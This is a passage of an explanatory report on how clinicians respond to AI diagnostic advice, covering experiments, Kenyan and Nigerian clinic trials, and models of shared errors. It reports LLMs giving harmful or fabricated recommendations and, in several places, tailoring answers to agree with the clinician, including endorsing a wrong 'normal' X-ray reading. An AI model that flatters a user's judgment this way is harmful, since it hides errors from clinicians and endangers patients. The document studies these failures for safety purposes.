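The table applies the same calculation to the other experiments and includes Goddard's study of British GPs for comparison. The last two columns show what each conditional rate would imply if the AI were wrong as rarely as in the lung trial, or in one case in ten.

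| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Harm per 100 cases with wrong advice | Harm per 100 cases overall | Overall, if 2.3% of advice were wrong | Overall, if 10% were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, lung slides | 2.3% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Goddard, prescribing | 30% | 17 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Qazi and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | 50% | about 29 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
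| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers | 30% | 37 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 30% | 60 | 18.0 | 1.4 | 6.0 |

The highest overall rate in the experiments as run is about 80 times the lowest, but only about six times the lowest if every row is given the same AI error rate. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how many errors the researchers planted. They had good reason to plant so many, because participants who read six vignettes with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would rarely see a wrong answer.

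The rows are not strictly comparable. Guo and Goddard counted right answers that people gave up, whereas the figures for Qazi and Dratsch compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference comes from losing the help of right advice. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to a wrong answer in the same way however rare wrong answers were, but they probably wouldn't. The older automation experiments showed that operators monitor a highly reliable system less closely, so the harm per wrong answer may rise as wrong answers become rarer. Conversely, an AI that is wrong half the time may soon lose its users' trust.

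### Why the conditional rates still differ

An AI's natural errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the lung trial, pathologists working alone were wrong in 72% of the reads in which the AI was wrong, but in only about 15% of those in which it was right, so the AI's errors could turn few correct diagnoses into wrong ones. A researcher who plants errors can put them in cases that most doctors would otherwise get right, where wrong advice can overturn far more correct diagnoses.

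It therefore helps to split the conditional rate in two:

overall harm = share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases the clinician would have got right alone × share of those right answers the clinician gives up

For the lung trial this is 2.3% × 28% × 35%, which again gives 0.23%. The last term is the closest to a measure of deference, and it varies less than the headline figures. It was 35% for the pathologists and roughly a third for Goddard's GPs. For Qazi's physicians it was about 32%, assuming they would have been as accurate alone as their colleagues were with good advice. On the same assumption, Dratsch's readers gave up between 45% and 75% of their right answers. In several quite different experiments, clinicians who would have been right gave up their answer about a third of the time. This pattern is only rough, because the pathologists' figure rests on 34 reads and the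 figure for Pakistan rests on two assumptions.

Low skill among clinicians can make this kind of harm look small. In an invented example, an AI image reader is wrong for 10% of the children with a cough at a district hospital, and clinicians abandon a third of their correct diagnoses when it is wrong. Per 1,000 children, the AI misreads 100. A clinician who would have diagnosed half of those 100 correctly loses about 17 correct diagnoses, while one who would have diagnosed only a fifth correctly loses about seven. The second clinician's patients are no better off, because the other 80 would have been misdiagnosed with or without the AI. That clinician is also less able to catch the software's errors.

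Part of the remaining variation comes from the task and from how the AI presents its answer. The lung pathologists ended up with the AI's wrong answer 46% of the time when deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, but 92% when telling two types of lung cancer apart. The 80% at the top of the published range comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment in radiology. Physicians followed a wrong LLM diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases with the standard output and in about 30% with step-by-step reasoning. When the LLM gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Perhaps surprisingly, the list seems to have made physicians less likely to doubt the LLM.

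Expertise usually helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that separated right advice from wrong, and reports that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians judging whether a child had autism. Trainees were right in 69% of cases when the software was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56% of cases when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. The figures for wrong advice come from only about ten decisions, so those percentages are very imprecise.

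### Written cases and real ones

The physicians in Qazi's study in Pakistan worked from written vignettes, so they could check ChatGPT's wrong answers only against the text, their reference sources and their own knowledge. The clinical officer with the feverish girl can also count her breaths and see the skin drawing in below her ribs. Examining a patient can therefore make a wrong answer easier to reject. But the physicians in the study had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and knew that someone would score their work, so a clinician with a full waiting room may check less carefully than they did.

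The lung trial used real patients' tissue, and Leroy and colleagues used real medical records, but neither study tested live care. In the lung trial, the pathologists had no time limit per case, no patient's treatment depended on their answers, and the researchers left out cases without a definite final diagnosis. The AI also had an advantage because its developers had trained it partly on slides from the same hospital. Its 2.3% error rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for a hospital in Pakistan or Kenya.

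None of these experiments tested clinical officers in a district hospital. Qazi's trial, which tested an LLM, comes closest to that setting, but its participants were qualified doctors. The British eye-tracking study is more relevant to an AI that misses pneumonia on an image, though its ten readers were breast-screening specialists in a rich country. As a first guess, a hospital could use the rates at which clinicians in such studies erred when the AI was wrong. To estimate how often wrong advice would lead to misdiagnosis overall, it would also need to measure how often the AI is wrong about the hospital's own patients, which can't be learned from a vignette study.

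## What happened when AI advice was tried in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics?

In live clinics in Kenya and Nigeria, AI advice improved clinicians' notes, but researchers could not show that it made patients healthier or sicker. Clinicians sometimes followed bad advice, but they ignored good advice more often. Most of this evidence comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise that runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most of the patients. The rest comes from two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. The bad advice in these studies came from the LLM's own mistakes, not from errors planted by researchers.

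### How AI Consult works

The original version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, dates from February 2024 and was a button in the electronic record. A clinician who wanted advice pressed it and picked one of four prompts. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes these prompts, which included a full review of the case and feedback on the note-keeping.

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The record has separate boxes for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinical officer fills in a box and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with long instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of how Penda's clinics work,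 and examples of entries that deserve each color rating. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

Green means the model flagged no concerns, and the officer sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then keep the entry, or change it and let the model check it again.

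Penda worked out by trial and error which problems should trigger a red alert. Missing vital signs do, so an officer who forgot to record how fast the feverish three-year-old was breathing might well get one. Penda was more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because acting on all of those alerts would have required too much change in how its clinicians worked. Penda also considered checking the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them.

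Before the green tick was added, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The tick solved that problem, but a busy clinician could also read it as proof that the entry is right. Physicians who rated a sample of visits for Korom and colleagues found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of those where the model last marked the diagnosis red, 35.3% where it was yellow and 20.5% where it was green. The colors are informative, but a green tick still left about a one-in-five chance of a diagnostic error and a one-in-three chance of a treatment error.

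### Nearly 40,000 visits with and without the alerts

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the model logged its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

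After a first month of settling in, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Combined with the 16% reduction, this implies that the raters found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. The same calculation gives about 57% and 49% for treatment errors.

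Those error rates are very high. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary on the study, warns that the high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline inflates absolute figures, such as the 22,000 visits a year in which Penda could supposedly avoid a diagnostic error, but it doesn't by itself inflate the relative reduction of 16%.

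The raters also disagreed a lot. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a diagnostic error scored 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one, so a bigger worry is that the tool made the care look better in the notes than it was. The raters saw only the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for the others. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, it found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI Consult group, compared with the human raters' 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had also been assessing the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

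In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Patients' behavior can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for care (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

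At first, the main problem was that clinicians paid little attention to the tool. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group, whose clinicians could see the alerts, and stayed at 40% in the other group. The share of AI-group visits with a red alert at the first check also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

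Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The model was running in the background, with its output hidden from the clinician, and had logged several red alerts for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died, and in that case the clinician did have the tool. The model recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and the researchers could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

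In three other reports from the AI group, the model failed to suggest something safer. One involved a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, and another a positive test for a stomach infection that the clinician had overlooked. These look like omission errors, though the reports don't show whether the clinicians were relying on the model to catch such problems. The reviewers found no case in which the model's advice had created a new danger, but staff can report only the problems they notice. OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

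### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

A second Penda study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked back at the advice given by the older push-button version between July and September 2024, when clinicians used it in 47% of consultations. Physicians read 1,469 records in which the clinician had asked for a full review, and compared the notes from before and after the model's reply.

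They judged 115 of the replies (7.8%) to contain harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern. The most common faults were recommending unsuitable medicines and failing to mention an important alternative diagnosis. Of the 115, 67 appeared in the final notes, 25 in full and 42 in part. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patients harmed by the advice.

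Fabrication was less common, occurring in 3.4% of replies, and some of it came from misreading local shorthand. The model interpreted "FGC", which the clinician used to mean "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is at about 1,800 metres, where that reading is unremarkable.

Clinicians under-relied on the model far more often than they followed harmful advice. They made no changes in response to the model in 917 records (62%). In 362 records, they went ahead with a potentially harmful plan of their own despite the model's helpful guidance, compared with 67 in which harmful advice reached the final notes. Clinicians interviewed in the parallel mixed-methods study said unsuitable suggestions, such as unavailable drugs, had undermined their confidence in the tool.

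Agweyu and colleagues also calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two percentages may not measure the same behavior, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice. When the researchers audited the major cases, they found that most were omissions, such as advice that supported a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. If a clinician has prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and the model's advice supports it, the antibiotic stays in the notes without anyone doing anything. Beneficial advice counts as followed only if the clinician changes something. Since most notes never changed, clinicians would appear to follow harmful advice more often than beneficial advice even if they had ignored the model completely.

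The audit covered only the major cases, so it's unclear how much of the gap this explains. An LLM that wrongly agrees with a clinician can still do harm, because the clinician may then not reconsider. The LLM made this kind of error in the case of the three-year-old girl, when it accepted that her X-ray was normal.

The review had no comparison group, and clinicians may have pressed the button mainly for difficult patients. It therefore can't show whether the tool made care better or worse.

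### The randomized trial

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues used the traffic-light version and ran from April to July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death.

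After exclusions, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. These raw rates slightly favor the control group, but the trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one. They were 102/4,591 in the AI group and 94/4,560 in the control group, so before adjustment the odds were 8% higher with the AI. After adjustment, they were 23% lower.

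The adjustment comes from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which has roughly this form:

log(odds of failure) = overall level + clinic's own level + officer's own level + effect of the AI

The model estimates the AI's effect while allowing for some clinics and officers having more failures than others, whether or not they use the AI. The 0.77 is that effect, converted from a logarithm to an odds ratio.

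The two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman were sicker, the AI group's raw failure rate would look worse just because more of its patients came from there. This effect can be large enough to reverse a result.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
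|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it. Something similar probably happened in the trial, although Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

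The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not prove a benefit, because it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from comments on a clinician's notes.

The notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds that the expert panel would find the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI, and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Some decisions changed much less. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C whose prescriptions the researchers checked, clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% with the AI and 79% without it.

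### A thousand red alerts

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

Most of those 716 cases must be under-reliance. Even if clinicians responded wrongly to all 82 alerts that the experts did not rate as safe and appropriate, that leaves at least 634 unjustified responses to good advice. By the same reasoning, clinicians completely rejected at least 150 good alerts. They followed unsafe advice in at most 42 cases.

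These figures may overstate the clinicians' mistakes, because the experts worked from the records, while the clinicians had met the patients. In Korom and colleagues' survey, a clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting everything, even when the vomiting was recorded in the notes.

The review also covered only red alerts. The trial reports no similar check of green ticks, so it can't show how often clinicians missed a problem because the model had not flagged it, which is the error most relevant to automation complacency. Low adherence to red alerts doesn't rule out this error, since a clinician can reject every red alert and still stop checking when a green tick appears.

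An alert can be especially useful if it prompts the clinician to go back to the patient for new information. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, gives an example in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect, which the model had not diagnosed. Njeri finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time.

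### Two plans for each patient in Kano

The Kano study tested whether a physician who had just examined the same patient would also think the AI had improved the plan, which the Penda studies could not test. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and mainly provide outreach and basic care. In understaffed public clinics, these workers may be the only clinicians a patient sees.

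Each of 660 patients saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and wrote a revised plan. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A physician then examined the patient independently, decided on the treatment, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those the physician had not chosen to test.

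The health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33% in response to the feedback. In 95% of cases they said the LLM had helped them provide better care, and they reported an error in only 0.5%. However, reporting an error meant extra paperwork, and in a survey at the end, 10 of 18 health workers agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

The physicians saw very little improvement in the revised plans. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was about one percentage point lower in the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

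Blood tests showed anaemia in 49 patients. The health workers' original plans would have tested four of them for it, and the revised plans would have tested five, but the revised plans called for 27 more anaemia tests overall. They also called for 15 more urine tests, which would have found one more infection. The LLM did reduce unnecessary malaria testing, although the study took place in the dry season, when few patients have malaria.

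Before one of the malaria tests disappeared, the LLM had told the health worker to make sure it was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test but kept the malaria drug in the plan. The patient did have malaria and would have tested positive, so the drug would have been the right one, but the same plan would have given a patient without malaria an unnecessary drug. The LLM's advice was correct and the health worker made the error in carrying it out, so a study that checked only the quality of the advice would have missed it.

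### Could the health workers tell good advice from bad?

The LLM in Kano suggested almost four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Abaluck and colleagues used another LLM, GPT-5, to sort the suggestions and judge whether the health worker had followed them. Their counts give the following rates.

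| Type of suggestion | Followed when it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Health workers could hardly tell the two kinds of advice apart when it concerned laboratory tests, but they were noticeably better at judging prescriptions and advice to patients. The overall rates, 37% and 34%, are close partly because many of the useful suggestions concerned the history and examination, and health workers seldom acted on those.

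The physician's plan is also an imperfect standard, since the LLM may sometimes have been right when the physician was wrong. Still, the results resemble those from Goddard's British GPs, who were also poor at separating good advice from bad. The health workers had been trained to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with. Having a clinician review AI advice is therefore a weak safeguard, even when the clinician rejects most of it.

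### Judging the notes and judging the patient

Abaluck and colleagues then gave the plans for 59 patients to academic physicians, who had the on-site physician's notes and the test results but had not met the patients. These reviewers found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the AI-assisted plans. In the on-site physicians' assessments of the same patients, the drop was only about four points and was not statistically significant.

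These patients are not typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. With so few patients, chance may also explain part of the gap. But the two groups of physicians differed even more clearly on which plan would do less harm. The academic reviewers strongly favored the revised plan, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference.

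Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often led health workers to change these patients' plans, although its instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority. The academic reviewers rated these changes highly. They had more training than the on-site physicians and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study can't show which group was right.

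Someone reviewing a clinician's notes can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, and an LLM can help the clinician with both. But neither the reviewer nor the LLM can account for signs the clinician didn't notice or write down, such as the skin drawing in below the feverish girl's ribs.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the missing information mattered. They replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's, kept the health worker's plan, and ran the LLM again. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from those the physician made, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

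The on-site physicians in Kano correctly guessed which plan was AI-assisted slightly more often than chance, and they tended to rate a plan more favorably if they believed the AI had helped with it. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the estimates, so this bias didn't explain the results. Penda's improvements in diagnosis and treatment are also based on ratings of notes, so they may overstate how much patients' care improved. The trial's main result is less exposed to this problem because it drew on follow-up calls.

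### Rare harms, public hospitals and inpatients

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect rare harms. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, we would expect two or three such cases among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, with about a one in ten chance of seeing none. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the control group, so two or three extra cases could easily go unnoticed. The independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool, but it can be hard to tell when a missed diagnosis resulted from the tool failing to give advice. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes.

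The clinics also had more safeguards than many public hospitals. Penda has laboratories and pharmacies on site, regular audits and peer review, and the community clinic in Kano can reach a physician by telemedicine at any time. The trial's follow-up calls may also have prompted some patients who were getting worse to seek help. In a public hospital without these safeguards, the same wrong advice could do more harm. Good advice might also help more there, because there are more mistakes to correct, provided the hospital has the drugs and tests the LLM recommends.

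None of the four studies included inpatients, and the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral, so the sickest children were missing from it. The results are also specific to the software versions tested. Both Penda versions used GPT-4o, and much stronger models have appeared since. A newer model would probably give less harmful advice, but clinicians might also check that advice less.

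Evidence from hospitals is starting to appear. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot in the emergency department of a tertiary hospital, which takes referrals from other hospitals. The system caused no apparent safety problems, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. A clinical officer with no specialist to call might keep using such a tool for longer, which could help or harm patients.

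## How much risk does a missing second check add?

None of the trials in Kenya and Nigeria compared the same AI with and without a later check by another person or test, so estimating the risk added by a missing check requires a model. If a later check would catch 60% of errors, losing it multiplies the number of errors that reach patients by 2.5, whether or not the clinician uses AI. This figure assumes the check fails on different patients from the clinician and the AI, which often isn't true.

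### A model with four numbers

Let h be the clinician's unaided error rate and q the AI's error rate. Let c be the chance that the clinician switches to the AI's answer when the clinician is right and the AI is wrong, and u the chance that the clinician switches when the clinician is wrong and the AI is right. A high c means over-reliance, and a low u means under-reliance.

Assume for now that the errors are independent, so the AI is wrong equally often whether or not the clinician is. Assume also that the clinician keeps a right answer when the AI agrees with it, and that a case both get wrong stays wrong. Then:

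final error = q[h + (1 − h)c] + (1 − q)h(1 − u)

The first half of the formula covers the patients the AI gets wrong, and the second half covers those it gets right.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 children have a cough, a clinician working alone would misdiagnose 30 of them (h = 0.30), an AI is wrong about 10 (q = 0.10), and c = u = 0.5. Of the 10 children the AI gets wrong, the clinician would also have got three wrong, and these remain errors. The clinician would have got the other seven right but gives up half of those answers, which adds 3.5 errors. Of the 90 children the AI gets right, the clinician would have misdiagnosed 27 and accepts the AI's correction for half of them, which leaves 13.5 errors. The total is 20 errors instead of 30, because the AI removes 13.5 and adds 3.5.

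The next scenario adds a later check that catches 60% of the remaining errors. This could be one good senior review, or three independent checks in a row, each catching just over a quarter of the errors that reach it.

| Errors that reach patients, per 100 | No later check | Later check catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 12 |
| With AI | 20 | 8 |

The AI reduces errors in both hospitals, but the unchecked hospital with AI still has more errors than the checked hospital without it. Improving the AI alone would not close this gap. Because this clinician rejects half of the AI's corrections, even a perfect AI would leave 15 errors per 100 in the unchecked hospital. The averages also understate how much the missing check matters for new errors. Of the 3.5 errors per 100 that the AI causes, 1.4 reach patients in the checked hospital, while all 3.5 reach them in the unchecked one.

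This simple model resembles one that Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) built for mammography in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. They use separate reader error rates for when the machine fails and when it succeeds, which here are 65% and 15%. They also warn against relying on averages. In their example, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. Making the machine miss a tenth as many of the easy cancers lowers the share of all cancers that the reader misses from 18.9% to only 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cancers, where readers depend on the machine much more, lowers it to 17.1%. Likewise, an AI that gets better at reading ordinary films might do little for a toddler with a faint haze beside her heart.

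A single error rate also gives a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary antibiotic the same weight. Strigini and colleagues considered only missed cancers and would use separate figures for false alarms. A hospital would also be wise to measure missed diagnoses and false alarms separately.

### When does the AI help at all?

Multiplying out the formula gives:

final error = h + q(1 − h)c − (1 − q)hu

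The middle term is the errors the AI causes and the last is the errors it removes. The AI helps if it removes more than it causes, which means q(1 − h)c must be smaller than (1 − q)hu. Solving for q gives the break-even error rate:

q < hu / [hu + (1 − h)c]

If c and u are equal, the break-even is h, so a clinician who accepts good and bad advice at the same rate benefits from any AI that is more accurate than they are. The health workers in Kano were roughly in this position, since they followed helpful and harmful suggestions at nearly the same rate.

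The condition becomes much stricter if clinicians accept wrong advice more readily than right advice. With h = 0.30, c = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the AI's break-even error rate falls to about 0.14. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time would then raise the clinician's errors from 30 to 34 per 100, even though it is more accurate than the clinician. This could happen with an image reader if a busy officer readily accepts "normal" results but has learned from false alarms to dismiss its warnings. The officer would then drop a correct suspicion of pneumonia when the image reader misses it, and ignore the image reader when it finds a pneumonia the officer missed.

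| Clinician's unaided error rate | Break-even if c = 0.3, u = 0.8 | Break-even if c = u | Break-even if c = 0.8, u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 53% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The same software can help one clinician and harm another, because good clinicians have less to gain from it. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalyzed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. The prompts helped readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it.

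Both c and u may also change when the AI changes. Suppose a new version halves the AI's error rate to 5%, and clinicians trust it so much that c rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The right answers they lose would fall only from 3.5 to about 3.2 per 100. Total errors would fall slightly, to 18.9, but by less than a hospital would expect from the AI's improved accuracy.

### When the clinician and the AI fail on the same patients

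Errors are rarely independent, because some patients are hard for everyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two readers with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. If it is zero, only the first term remains. In the paper's example, readers who are wrong 10% and 5% of the time are both wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 5% if the better reader is wrong only when the other is too. For the clinician and AI in the illustration above, the range is 3% to 10%.

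In the illustration, the final error stays at 20 per 100 despite this overlap, as long as c equals u. If the AI is wrong only about children whom the clinician would also have misdiagnosed, it can't overturn any correct diagnoses, but it can also correct fewer wrong ones, and the two effects cancel out.

The overlap does make the errors harder to find. If a clinician and an AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a child has pneumonia, they agree, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends sending disagreements between the clinician and the AI to an independent second clinician. Even if the second clinician were always right, three errors per 100 would remain if the clinician's and the AI's errors were independent, and ten if they overlapped fully.

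AI and clinician errors can overlap heavily. In the Guangzhou lung trial, the AI and the unaided pathologist were both wrong in 1.6% of reads, about four times the 0.4% expected if their errors were independent. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. In eight cases, all five systems gave a wrong first diagnosis, and in seven of those, every physician response was also wrong.

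Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Amoei and colleagues recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 versions of a program, written independently by separate teams. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, probably because some inputs were harder to handle.

A hospital could measure how often clinicians and the AI are wrong about the same patients by having clinicians diagnose a set of patients before they see the AI's answer. Amoei and colleagues work through an invented audit of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases, roughly half the rate in the audit. Showing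 that errors are independent is much harder. If an audit has to show that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. A district hospital can't realistically check 20,000 diagnoses against a reliable standard, so it should probably assume some overlap.

### Common-cause failure

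Two checks that have nothing else in common can both fail on a difficult patient, but a common-cause failure comes from a single fault that the hospital may be able to remove. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that the same cause could plausibly disable, usually because they share features such as a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. If one component is found to be deficient, the NRC also raises its estimate of the chance that the others in the group will fail. This increase often accounts for a substantial part of the added risk.

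By the same reasoning, the low score on the three-year-old girl's X-ray, the officer's note and the LLM's comment belong in one group. If the officer phones a doctor and begins by saying "the X-ray is normal", the doctor's opinion belongs there too. The call could still save her if the doctor asks how fast she is breathing. A hospital that discovers one such miss should suspect the image reader's results for other toddlers, just as the NRC would suspect the neighbouring pumps.

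An LLM can also tailor its answer to the clinician's. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which researchers examined 58 sampled cases. The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Some of that agreement may have been justified, but a model that often repeats the clinician's diagnoses is a weak check on them.

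Shared training data is harder to see. Amoei and colleagues point out that an LLM trained on text by doctors may reproduce the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Two AI systems are likely to have even more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, or when both were more accurate. Choosing models from different families may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true-or-false claims and found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, but both models still accepted roughly 9% of the false claims.

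Adding more models also has limits. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. That figure rests on only 17 problems and may not apply to medicine, but it suggests that the number of models that agree is a poor measure of safety. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes in which physicians' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than LLMs' errors did from one another. A clinician who forms their own view first may therefore add more redundancy than another LLM.

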